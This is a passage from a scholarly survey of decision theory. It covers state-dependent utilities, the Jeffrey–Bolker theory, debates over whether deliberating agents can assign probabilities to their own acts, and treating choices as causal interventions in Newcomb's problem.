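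In the umbrella problem, rain has probability 0.4 and a soaking has utility −5, so leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 0.4 × (−5) = −2. Suppose a superstitious agent thinks that leaving it at home raises the probability of rain to 0.8, but minds a soaking only half as much. The expected utility is still 0.8 × (−2.5) = −2. The same adjustment works for all acts at once. If state s has a new, positive probability q(s) under some act, we multiply the utility of that act's outcome in s by P(s)/q(s). Each product of probability and utility is then the same as before, so we cannot tell the superstitious agent from the ordinary one by their choices.

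In this construction, the utility of an outcome depends on the state as well as on the act. Baccelli gives another in which it depends only on the act. Let f pay 49, 25 or 1 in three states and g pay 2, 2 or 32. An agent who gives the states probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and whose utility is the amount of money x, values f the same as a sure 25 and g the same as a sure 8. But f is also worth a sure 25 if the states have probabilities 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 under f and utility is √x, because the expected utility is then 5. And g is also worth a sure 8 if the states have probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 under g and utility is log₂ x, because the expected utility is then 3.

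Economists naturally read such cases as moral hazard. A manager can make high profits more likely by working harder, but the effort is unpleasant, and the two effects may offset each other. If only the probabilities varied with the act, the preferences would violate Savage's axioms. The axioms therefore rule out some ways an agent might think states depend on acts, but not all.

A similar problem affects the probabilities of states even when acts play no part. *State-Dependent Utilities* discusses agents who can receive prizes in two currencies. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and the agent is indifferent between a dollar in the first state and a dollar in the second. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both states, the states are equally probable. If we assume that a yen is worth the same in both, the first state is twice as probable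 as the second. The agent's preferences do not determine which currency's value we should hold constant.

One response is to observe more kinds of choice. Schenone's *Causality* (2017) develops a Savage-style theory in which the agent chooses interventions as well as bets. An analyst called Alex can bet on Mr Kane's lifetime earnings after observing that Kane earned a college degree, or after forcing Kane to get one. If Alex's preferences among the bets differ between the two cases, Alex does not treat observing the degree as equivalent to imposing it. The comparison works because the degree is someone else's. When an agent bets on the results of its own act, it both observes the act and brings it about, so there is no such pair of cases to compare.

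### Ranking impossible acts

Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including functions that correspond to nothing it could do. The philosopher John Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption. Herrmann (2023) points out in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* that even with 10 states and 10 outcomes, there are 10 billion functions to rank.

The content of some of these acts is a bigger problem than their number. Jeffrey's example is a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take the offer seriously, an agent would have to believe that someone could make war and weather depend on a coin. Anyone who came to believe that would also revise their probabilities for war and weather, which are the probabilities the gamble was meant to measure. The measurement assumes that considering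 an act leaves the agent's other credences unchanged, and here it would not. Jeffrey raised this objection against an earlier theory by Frank Ramsey, but Herrmann notes that it applies equally to Savage's.

Using response functions as states makes the difficulty worse. Schipper calls an act coherent if the outcome it assigns to each state is one that some available option would produce in that state. With two options and two outcomes, there are four response functions and 16 Savage acts, of which only four are coherent. In Newcomb's problem, the four functions and four payoffs give 4⁴ = 256 Savage acts, of which only 2⁴ = 16 are coherent. None of these 16 is a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state. For instance, if the opaque box is empty whichever option the agent takes, the agent cannot get exactly a million dollars. But Savage derives both probabilities and utilities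 from preferences involving constant acts, so the preferences that would give the figure of 0.81 a behavioural meaning are about impossible prospects.

Schipper considers three remedies and finds them all unsatisfactory. We could keep only the states in which every outcome is available under some option. Applied to the contents of Newcomb's box, this would delete "always full" and "always empty", the only two states that someone who believes the contents are fixed would accept. We could keep only the coherent acts, but preferences among so few acts reveal much less about the agent's beliefs. Or we could let the agent rank incoherent acts, treating them as badly drafted contracts, which people do sign, but it is unclear how to present such a choice to the agent or what to infer from it.

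Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, try to save Savage's theory by requiring fewer constant acts, which are acts that yield the same outcome in every state. In Savage's own example, a man takes over making an omelette after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. A constant act that yields a six-egg omelette would have to make a good omelette even with a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many events, acts and outcomes. The agent's preferences among bets that yield the better constant outcome if some event occurs, and the worse one otherwise, determine the probabilities of events. For an act that ranks between the two constant acts, the agent likes some bet of this kind exactly as much, and the act's utility is the probability of winning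 that bet.

This avoids the miraculous omelette. But it does not help if the set of states consists of all the response functions for a problem, because by Schipper's argument every constant act is then incoherent, including the two that Gaifman and Liu need.

Another approach is to derive the states from the agent's preferences instead of assuming them in advance. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes acts in a simple language with conditional sentences, and its theorem constructs the states and outcomes together with the probabilities and utilities. This fits the view that we choose which states form the columns of a decision table, but it leaves open whether the agent is right about what its acts would bring about.

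### The Jeffrey–Bolker alternative

Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker did without Savage's separate sets of acts, states and outcomes. In their theory, all three are propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how welcome their truth would be. The set of propositions contains every combination that "and", "or" and "not" can form, but it need not contain a gamble that ties war to a coin. If A and B are incompatible, "A or B" must rank between them. A second axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose that A and B are equally welcome and that C is incompatible with both and more welcome than either. If "A or C" is exactly as welcome as "B or C", then A and B are equally probable, and the axiom requires every suitable C to give the same verdict. With some technical conditions, Bolker proved that such preferences have a representation in which the utility of A is

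U(A) = Σ P(s|A) · U(A and s)

This is EDT's formula.

Herrmann judges the two theories by two requirements, richness and austerity. Richness requires the agent's model to include everything the agent reasons about, including itself. Austerity requires the model to exclude anything the agent considers impossible. Savage's theory fails richness because it gives the agent no credences about its own acts, though some decision theorists consider this an advantage. It fails austerity because it includes gambles the agent considers impossible, such as Jeffrey's. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory satisfies austerity and comes close to satisfying richness, but Herrmann still objects that it does not represent how an agent works out which options it has.

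Savage's theory and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory treat probability differently, as an example from Herrmann shows. He would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week. But he would rather learn that there will be "war or fine weather" than "war or a billion dollars", because the second report would almost certainly mean war. Savage's theory does not allow this reversal, since the two gambles he compares would have the same probability of war. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, each proposition has its own probability, so the probability of war can depend on which report he learns. An agent can therefore believe or deny that an act and a state are evidentially independent, whereas the denial cannot be expressed in Savage's notation.

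Even so, an agent's preferences among propositions do not settle whether it believes that states are independent of its acts. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, we can replace P(A) by P(A) · (c·U(A) + d) and rescale the utilities to match without changing the agent's ranking of propositions. Here c and d are constants that keep every probability positive and make the total 1. Suppose that the agent in the umbrella problem has equal credence in the two acts and gives rain a probability of 0.4 given either. With c = 0.1 and d = 1.15, the probability of rain is still 0.4 given that the agent carries the umbrella, but falls to 0.4 × 0.65/0.95, or about 0.27, given that it leaves the umbrella at home.

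Herrmann describes two ways to make the probabilities unique. We can require that utilities have no upper or lower limit, or we can add the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable, as data in their own right. Savage's theory yields unique probabilities without either addition, but Baccelli's examples show that it does so only if we look for a representation in which probabilities and utilities do not vary with the act or the state.

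### Where convention ends

We are free to choose the columns of a decision table, and we can always choose them so that the states are evidentially independent of the act and the table reproduces the agent's conditional probabilities. When an agent satisfies Savage's axioms, describing it with one probability per state is also partly a convention, because other descriptions fit its choices equally well.

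Which response functions are possible is a matter of fact, not convention. For example, whether the contents of a box can still change when someone reaches for it is a fact about the box. Whether the act is independent of the response function that actually holds is also a matter of fact. In the drug example, the act is independent for patients whose treatment depends on a fair coin toss but not for patients who choose for themselves, and redrawing the table changes neither fact. An agent that has not randomised its choice therefore needs some other reason to believe that its act is unrelated to how the world would respond.

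## Can an agent assign probabilities to the act it is choosing?

Evidential independence is a condition on P(s|a), and the usual definition of P(s|a) requires a value for P(a), the agent's credence that it will do a. Some philosophers deny that an agent can have this credence, or has any use for it, while it is still deciding. One of them, Wolfgang Spohn, inferred from this that a choice has no causes from the chooser's point of view. If that is right, an agent may always treat the states it cannot influence as independent of its act.

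### Spohn's principle

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts among which the agent is choosing, except trivial ones such as the probability of 1 that an act has given itself. He thought almost anyone would find it absurd to have degrees of belief about things one can do or not do as one pleases. The agent must have full control of its acts, but only within the model. Walking to the shop can be an act in a model that leaves out anything that might stop the walker, but in a model that represents each step separately, it is a result and can have a probability.

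People seem to have such probabilities, as when someone says she is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes her to mean that she will probably not face a situation in which wearing shorts is best, such as a heatwave, a change of fashion or a bribe of 1,000 marks. Once she has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn therefore limits the principle to acts "presently at issue". An agent may still predict its later choices by predicting the situations it will be in.

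The principle also affects events that depend on acts. In the windscreen case, the probability of smashing is 0.05 if the driver pays and 0.9 if not. If the driver also has an overall credence of 0.3 in a smashed windscreen, it follows that

P(pay) = (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.05) ≈ 0.71

A driver with no credence in paying therefore cannot have an overall credence in a smashed windscreen, only one credence given paying and another given not paying. Spohn concludes that anyone who gives an event an unconditional probability in a decision model assumes that the agent regards the event as independent of the agent's acts. Every state in Savage's theory has an unconditional probability. On this view, states are evidentially independent of acts because the agent has probabilities for states and none for acts.

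For other events, Spohn prefers a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which each act has its own probability distribution over consequences. Fishburn showed how to translate such a model back into Savage's terms by using response functions as states, but Spohn preferred not to assign probabilities to the conditionals these functions express. Jeffrey's theory violates the principle because it treats acts as propositions with probabilities. Without those probabilities, Spohn says, it would differ from Fishburn's only in minor ways.

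EDT can survive this change if conditional probabilities need not be ratios of unconditional ones. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, suggests that an agent's credences may have gaps, provided that someone could fill them in consistently. But if an agent has enough conditional probabilities, they determine the probability of its act. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks that 90 per cent of one-boxers find the million and 10 per cent of two-boxers do. Suppose it also thinks that it will take one box with probability 0.9 if the opaque box is full and 0.1 if it is empty. Its credence in taking one box must then be 0.5 to be consistent with all four figures.

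### Bets on one's own act

Spohn's betting argument starts from the premise that people's credences can be read from the odds at which they will bet. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain should pay up to 30 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if it rains. The second premise is that a person's willingness to bet on her own act depends on what she stands to gain and not on the odds. Spohn concludes that she has no credence in the act.

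To see why the second premise is plausible, suppose an agent can do A or B, and A is worth 20 dollars less to her than B. Someone offers her a bet that costs 60 dollars and returns 100 if she does A. If she takes the bet and does A, she gains 40 on the bet and loses 20 by giving up B, so she ends up 20 dollars better off than if she had refused and done B. She should accept no matter how unlikely she thought A was before the offer. If the bet cost 90, she would gain only 10 on it, so she should decline and do B.

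She will buy the bet and do A whenever the gain on the bet exceeds 20 dollars. The highest price she will pay therefore depends on the size of the prize:

| Prize if she does A | Highest price | Price divided by prize |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 0.98 |

These prices measure the 20 dollars by which she prefers B. If they measured a credence, the last column would be constant. She would pay up to 100 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if she does B, since she wants to do B anyway. With a prize of 100, her supposed probabilities would then be 0.8 for A and 1 for B, although she can do only one of them.

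Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning assumes the agent is certain that she will do A once she has bet on it. If she has doubts, she might refuse even at a price of 60, because she would lose the 60 if she went on to do B. But the argument works almost as well if she thinks only that she would probably do A after betting on it. The offer then raises her credence in A, so we cannot use her response to work out what her credence was before the offer.

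This repaired version would also rule out an agent's predictions of her own future choices, which Spohn and Isaac Levi, the thesis's other main defender, both came to allow. Offering her a bet on whether she will go to the gym next month also gives her a reason to go. If she forgot the bet as soon as she made it, it could not motivate her later, so it could still measure her probability of going. This would not work for present acts, because an agent who decides on the act and the bet together has no time to forget.

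Rabinowicz therefore accepts that agents have no betting rates for the acts they are choosing, and concludes that credences and betting rates are different things. Even in ordinary cases, an offer to bet can change a credence. For example, a stranger who wants to bet against a horse may know something about it. Alan Hájek makes the same reply. According to James Joyce, Levi's version of the betting argument shows only that credences in acts are hard to measure.

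Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would measure an agent's credence in an act A that she is choosing. She agrees to a bet on A with a prize S and a price C, without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Buying has an expected gain of P(A) · S − C, and selling has C − P(A) · S. If she judges the arrangement by the worse of the two, she accepts only when C/S equals P(A). With a credence of 0.3 and a prize of 100, she would accept only a price of 30. The bet gives her no extra reason to do A or to avoid it, because she does not know which side she will be on. Nobody is likely to use this method, since it requires total ignorance about the side and a disputed rule for choosing under such ignorance. But it shows that a credence in one's present act can have some connection to betting.

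### Levi's argument

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak thesis and a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as something she might do. The strong thesis is that she should not assign probabilities to taking one option rather than another, although she can be certain that she will take one of them. Levi considers such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" if they play no part in calculating expected values, but he does not call them incoherent.

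Levi's argument uses the bet on the preferred act. Suppose the agent has credences in her options, and that these are her betting rates. She will pay up to 100 for a bet that returns 100 if she does B, so her betting rate for B is 1 and she is certain that she will do B. By the weak thesis, A is then no longer an option. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks they must sometimes rule something out, so he denies that the agent has credences in her options.

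Rabinowicz replies that wanting to do two things together does not imply being willing to do either by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if she is not sure she will swerve. In the same way, someone might like the combination of betting on B and doing B without being willing to pay as much for the bet as its prize, since at that price the bet could lose her money but never make her any. Levi answers that if "bet on B and do B" is one of her options, she must be sure that choosing it will bring it about. If she is unsure whether she will do B, B is not under her control and she is deciding only whether to bet.

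Herrmann sets out two other replies from Joyce. The first is that Levi's bets show only that the agent is certain of her act once she has finished deliberating, which nobody denies. She may still be unsure while she deliberates. In the second, Joyce rejects the weak thesis because being certain that one will not do something is different from being unable to do it. A vegetarian may be certain that she won't order the steak even though nothing prevents her.

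This second reply matters because Levi's conclusion does not depend on bets. The philosopher Frederic Schick imagined an agent who knows her options, how she will rank them, and that she will choose the one she ranks highest. She can deduce what she will do, which Schick thought would leave her with no choice to make. If Joyce is right, she still has a choice even though she knows how it will turn out.

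### Do act probabilities do any work?

Spohn came to argue mainly from parsimony. An agent chooses the act she likes best, and how much she likes an act depends on what she thinks it would lead to and how much she would like that. Her credence that she will do it plays no part. A decision model should contain only the attitudes that show up in choices and preferences, so it should leave this credence out. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn adds that he knows of no decision rule that uses probabilities of acts to determine which act is best.

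His view holds in EDT, since raising P(a) from 0.2 to 0.7 does not change V(a) as long as P(s|a) stays the same. But act probabilities can matter in Lewis's version of CDT. Herrmann notes, following Hájek, that they matter in some versions of CDT when acts are correlated with dependency hypotheses.

An example by Gibbard and Harper shows how. Death is waiting for a traveller in either Aleppo or Damascus, having predicted where the traveller would go, and his predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. Let surviving be worth 1 and dying 0. If the traveller has a credence p in choosing Aleppo, her credence that Death is there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. CDT then gives

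U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If p is 0.75, the values are 0.3 and 0.7, so she should go to Damascus. If p is 0.25, the values are reversed and she should go to Aleppo. CDT's advice therefore depends on what she expects to do. In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent expects to do, because taking the second box always adds 1,000 dollars.

Rabinowicz uses the same case to argue that credences in acts help to explain how deliberation unfolds. As the traveller leans towards Aleppo, she becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes her lean back towards Damascus. Act probabilities can also save effort, because the agent need not think much about an unattractive option that she will probably not take. Even if they were useless, that would not be a reason to drop them, because someone who had good evidence this morning that she would order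 red wine tonight still has that evidence when the waiter arrives. Spohn replied privately to Rabinowicz that the first two points turn decision theory into a theory of the process of deliberation, for which it is quite unsuited.

Joyce agrees with Spohn that an agent should not count the likelihood of an act as a reason for doing it. He still allows her to assign probabilities to her acts, because an agent who controls an act must be sure that deciding on it will lead her to do it. If she also has a credence that she will decide on A, she must have one in A. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reply that the certainty is conditional, and that one can have a conditional credence without a credence in the condition. Frank Ramsey had already made this point in 1929. Joyce's stronger reason for allowing act probabilities is that changes in the agent's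 credences about her decision are part of how she decides.

### Deciding as a way of knowing

A third argument for the thesis is based on agency. An agent who deliberates treats the act as up to her. If she predicts the act from evidence, she treats it as something that will happen whatever she decides. So she cannot deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time without denying her own control.

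Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, develops this argument with an example from Berislav Marušić. Someone who has kept 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions is considering whether to train for a marathon. Another person will run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is also 30 per cent. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But it is up to the first person whether she keeps training, and Vavova thinks it would be a mistake for her to treat giving up like losing the lottery.

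Hájek asks why this should disrespect her agency when the bookmaker's prediction does not. Vavova replies that the bookmaker's prediction also ignores her agency, but harmlessly, because the bookmaker does not have to decide whether she will train. Vavova's conclusion is weaker than Spohn's, since she holds that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. A smoker who wants to quit should know how often people fail, because the failure rate is a reason to arrange support. The marathon example also involves many future acts of training, which Spohn and Levi allow agents to predict.

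Hájek has another objection, which applies directly to present acts. If an agent's credences about his choice vanish when he starts deliberating and return when he finishes, he has changed them twice without conditioning on any evidence. He also loses credences about things that depend on the choice. Suppose his wife will worry if he goes on holiday to Iraq but not if he goes to Italy. Then while he is choosing between them, he can have no credence that she will worry. It also seems odd that onlookers may have credences about his choice when he may not, since he knows more about it than they do.

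Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, then found new evidence, and is now walking in the garden thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75 per cent would be misleading, and she does not yet have a new one. For present choices, they find a deeper reason for the gap in the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. People normally answer the question "Do I believe that it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining, rather than by studying themselves. Similarly, an agent answers "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do. A hotel guest deciding whether to order toast would be puzzled if someone also asked whether he expected to order it.

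Liu and Price think much of the dispute is verbal. For Joyce, forming an intention involves acquiring a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, so a deliberating agent has credences in her acts, which grow stronger as she makes up her mind. Ramsey and Levi reserve words such as "belief" and "prediction" for opinions based on evidence, and treat an intention as a different state of mind. All of them agree that the agent settles what she will do by deciding, not by weighing evidence about herself. The word "agent" is ambiguous too. If a phone in someone's pocket predicts her choices while she makes them, the person and the phone together have a credence in her present act, though the person alone may have none.

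Joyce gives the name "evidential autonomy thesis" to the shared idea that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about what she will do to the evidence she already has. Liu and Price question whether self-fulfilling belief is enough to explain this. Suppose a coin has "This toss came up heads" written on its heads side and "This toss came up tails" on its tails side. The sentence that lands face up makes itself true, but we can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. They think Moran's account explains how deliberation differs from the coin toss, because someone who is deciding has stopped treating her act as a question to be settled by evidence.

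Even if Joyce is right, the thesis concerns P(a), while act-state independence concerns P(s|a). Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has always taken both boxes, and has a credence of 0.2 that she will take one box this time. With the usual conditional probabilities of a full box, 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, her credence in a full box is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. She then exercises her autonomy, ignores her record and becomes certain that she will take one box. This does not change the conditional probabilities, so her credence in a full box rises to 0.9. To conclude that her choice is no evidence about what is in the box, she would need a stronger principle, such as Huw Price's claim, which Joyce quotes approvingly, that agents treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects.

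### A gap in arguments from Savage's theorem

The thesis also affects what Savage's theorem can prove about credences. Many philosophers use the theorem to argue that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Their premises are that a rational agent satisfies the axioms, that any agent who does so behaves as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function, and that this function describes the agent's actual credences.

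Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that the argument needs another premise. Savage's probability function covers only sets of states, so the argument must assume that these include everything in which the agent has a credence. They do not include acts, because each state is compatible with both doing an act and not doing it. So someone could be 70 per cent confident of ordering red wine and 70 per cent confident of not ordering it without violating any of Savage's axioms.

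If deliberation crowds out prediction, the agent has no credences in her own acts for Savage's function to omit. But the function also omits outcomes that depend on what she does, such as whether she will eat dinner tomorrow. A defender of the argument would have to say that she has no credences in these either, although most people are fairly sure that they will eat dinner tomorrow. Elliott finds the thesis implausible and concludes that the argument is incomplete. Extending Savage's function to acts and outcomes would not complete the argument, because preferences among Savage's acts are compatible with many extensions, some of which violate the laws of probability.

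### From no probabilities to no causes

In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn derives from the first principle a second one, that acts are exogenous in a decision model, meaning that they have no causes in it. Such an act can be evidence only about its own effects. So in Newcomb's problem, taking only one box is no evidence that it is full, and the agent should take both. Spohn therefore regards the second principle as an account of what CDT is.

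Spohn acknowledges that the derivation also assumes we can derive causal relations from probabilities. He relies on the standard theory of causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. An arrow from a state s to an act a would require probabilities P(a|s), so a model without probabilities for acts has no arrow into the act. Without such an arrow, no common cause can link the act to a state, and any correlation between them must come from the act's influence on the state.

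The patient deciding whether to take the drug can test this derivation. Half of all patients are severely ill, but 80 per cent of those who take the drug are, and only 20 per cent of those who do not. If she adopts all three figures as her own credences, they imply that

P(drug) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

Spohn's first principle forbids this, so she must give up either the overall figure of 0.5 or the figures of 0.8 and 0.2. If she drops 0.5, her probability of recovery is 0.58 whether or not she takes the drug, and she refuses it because of the side effects. If she drops 0.8 and 0.2 and uses 0.5 for both acts, her probability of recovery is 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it, so she takes it.

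Neither model assigns a probability to taking the drug, but the first gives the same recommendation as EDT and the second the same as CDT. Spohn's 1977 principle does not determine which she should use. In the 1977 paper, Spohn removed the unconditional probabilities of events that depend on acts and kept the conditional ones, as Fishburn's model does. Treating severity this way would lead her to refuse the drug, and the same approach to Newcomb's problem would recommend taking one box.

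The theory of causal networks does not support the second model either. It applies only if the network includes every common cause of the variables in it. When two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, the theory implies that something is missing from the network. The correlation between severity and taking the drug is therefore a reason to draw an arrow into the act. Spohn instead assumes that there is no such arrow, so he has to remove the correlation.

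Levi's treatment of Newcomb's problem shows that the first principle does not lead to CDT by itself. On his view, the remaining theories weigh outcomes by their probabilities given each act, and they assign acts the same values as Jeffrey's theory. Levi avoids the advice to take one box by denying that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He takes the story to specify the probability of each choice given each forecast. To calculate the probability of each forecast given each choice, the agent also needs a probability for the forecast. Together with the story's probabilities, this implies a probability for the act. For instance, if the predictor forecasts one-boxing 10 per cent of the time and 90 per cent of each kind of forecast are correct, the agent must have a credence of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in taking one box.

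An agent can also have a credence in her act when the act's causes reveal nothing about the state. A patient might think she is 50 per cent likely to take the drug and be sure that her inclination to take it has nothing to do with how ill she is. So whether a model assigns a probability to the act is a separate question from whether the act's causes are evidence about the state.

### The agent's view and the observer's

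Spohn distinguishes two perspectives on an act. An observer who wants to explain the act can find its causes, and may even find that they determined it. The agent has to work out what to do, and from this practical point of view the act is uncaused and free. Spohn thinks this reconciles free will with determinism.

Spohn considers the objection that the agent's causal picture is just the observer's complete picture with the arrows into the act removed. He replies that the observer cannot do without the agent's view. People try, with some success, to act as they should, so a theory of how they behave must include a theory of how they should behave, much as mechanics uses the ideal case of motion without friction. He adds that even a demon that knew the position of every particle and all the laws of physics would need the concept of happiness to predict whether someone will be happy tomorrow,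 and would need a normative perspective of its own to understand what people say about reasons and norms.

Even if nobody can do without the agent's perspective, an agent who takes it up may still know something about the causes of her choice. The patient may know while she deliberates that severe pain leads people to take the drug, and that severely ill patients have more such pain. Whether her own choice is evidence of severe illness depends on what leads her to make it and on what she already knows about her condition. Both stay the same when the model leaves out the probability of her act.

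## Treating a choice as an intervention in a causal model

Spohn held that an act has no causes in the agent's own model of a decision. Researchers who work with causal graphs have made the related proposal that an agent should treat its choice as an intervention, which would lead it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whether an agent may treat its choice this way depends on what an intervention is.

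### What counts as an intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a causal system with one equation for each variable. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the equation for a variable X is X = F(Pa, U), where Pa stands for the direct causes of X that the model includes and U, the error term, sums up the causes it leaves out. To intervene on X, we replace this equation with X = x and leave the other equations unchanged. We can do this on paper for any variable, even if nothing in the world could set it this way.

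The philosopher James Woodward requires more. On his account, an intervention is itself a variable I, which stands for some event or process that changes X. If we want to use I to find out whether X causes Y, it must meet four conditions:

1. I is the only thing that determines X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
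4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie between I and Y on the route through X.

A placebo effect violates the second condition. If patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, not because of what was in it, giving the pill affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. The third condition rules out a subtler mistake. Low atmospheric pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms. If an experimenter checks the pressure and then moves the barometer's needle by hand to match it, low readings will still go with storms, although the needle does not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who tried to explain causation in terms of what a free agent can bring about. The experimenter's act is free but is not an intervention, whereas a randomising device that moved the needle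 would intervene without being an agent.

In a 2003 book, Woodward also required I to be statistically independent of every cause of Y that does not lie on a route through X. Decision theorists call such causes states, so act-state independence is part of the definition of an intervention. An agent that describes its choice as an intervention therefore asserts that the choice is independent of the states, but gives no reason to believe it.

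In Newcomb's problem, let X be the choice and Y the money the agent receives. The agent's disposition leads to its decision and also affects the money through the prediction, along a path that bypasses the choice. An ordinary decision therefore fails the third condition. A coin toss that the predictor could not foresee would meet all four conditions.

Many everyday acts qualify as interventions. Nothing in the wiring of a house influences when someone reaches for the light switch, so flipping the switch is a good way to learn what it controls. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, conjectures that people and some other animals treat their voluntary acts as interventions by default. He regards it as a contingent fact that many of these acts meet the conditions for an intervention, so the default can mislead.

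### One formula for both sides

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used interventions to reinterpret the dispute between EDT and CDT. They proposed that both sides can use Jeffrey's formula and choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility, and that the two sides disagree only about what to condition on. One-boxers condition on the event that the agent takes one box, while two-boxers condition on an action that brings this event about.

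We can add an intervention variable I to the graph for Newcomb's problem. Let C be the agent's disposition, B its choice and F the contents of the opaque box. Arrows run from C to B, from C to F, and from I to B. Setting I to "one" or "both" forces the corresponding choice, and setting it to "off" leaves the choice to the disposition.

The derivation uses the Causal Markov Condition, according to which every variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. This lets us write the probability of a complete course of events as

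P(I, C, B, F) = P(I) · P(C) · P(B|I, C) · P(F|C)

Summing over B removes the third factor, because the probabilities of the choices add up to 1. Summing over C then gives

P(I, F) = P(I) · Σ P(C) · P(F|C) = P(I) · P(F)

Dividing by P(I) shows that P(F|I) = P(F), so the intervention is not evidence about the box.

As before, let each disposition have probability 0.5, let the predictor read the disposition without error, and let the agent follow it with probability 0.9 when I is off. Suppose also that "one" and "both" each have probability 0.01. Then

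P(full | takes one box) = (0.98 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.892

P(full | intervenes to take one box) = 0.5

Jeffrey's formula gives taking one box a value of 892,000 and taking both a value of 109,000 if we condition on acts. If we condition on interventions instead, the values are 500,000 and 501,000, the same as in causal decision theory.

The derivation depends on where the Causal Markov Condition comes from. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* cites a theorem of Pearl's, which states that the condition holds in a model without causal loops if its exogenous variables are independent of one another. In the Newcomb graph, I and C have no causes, so the theorem already assumes that they are independent. The graph extends this independence from the disposition to the contents of the box, but it doesn't explain why the disposition and the intervention should be independent.

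Another question is whether the calculation is still Jeffrey's. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, notes that Glymour and Meek take I to be off in the actual situation and treat its other values as hypothetical. Interventions then have probability zero, so the usual definition of conditional probability does not apply to them. Pearl's P(y|do(x)) has a similar problem, since it only looks like a conditional probability. Huber replies that we can build it from conditional probabilities. The earlier formula for P(e | do(a)) does this by averaging P(e|s, a) over the act's direct causes s, weighted by P(s). Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT in which the agent conditions on its total evidence, which often includes the fact that it alone brought about the act.

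An evidentialist can accept the formula but reject its weights, since EDT uses P(s|a) instead. Choosing between these weights means choosing between CDT and EDT, unless the agent knows it has intervened. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, observes that sophisticated evidentialists often reach CDT's verdicts by holding confounders fixed, even if they do not describe it that way.

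### Choosing for one's intervening self

An agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to think it is intervening, because the predictor is right about nine people in ten but would be right about only half of those who intervened. Stern describes how a two-boxer could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that it is not intervening, and "choose only for your intervening self".

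In the example above, an agent that takes one box has a credence of only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 that it has intervened. EDT's figure of 0.892 is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.9, so conditioning on the act already accounts for a possible intervention. The two-boxer wants the agent to ignore the other 98 per cent of cases because no genuine choice occurs in them. People who think ordinary deliberation is enough for a choice, whatever caused it, have no reason to agree. Glymour and Meek have therefore turned a disagreement about rationality into one about agency, which may be just as hard to resolve.

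### Choices without a suitable intervention

Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no intervention for the agent to condition on. A predictor can be wrong 10 per cent of the time for two reasons. The agent may sometimes depart from a disposition that the predictor reads perfectly, or the disposition may determine the choice while the predictor sometimes misreads it. The probabilities of choice and contents can be identical in the two cases:

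| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Opaque box empty | 0.05 | 0.45 |

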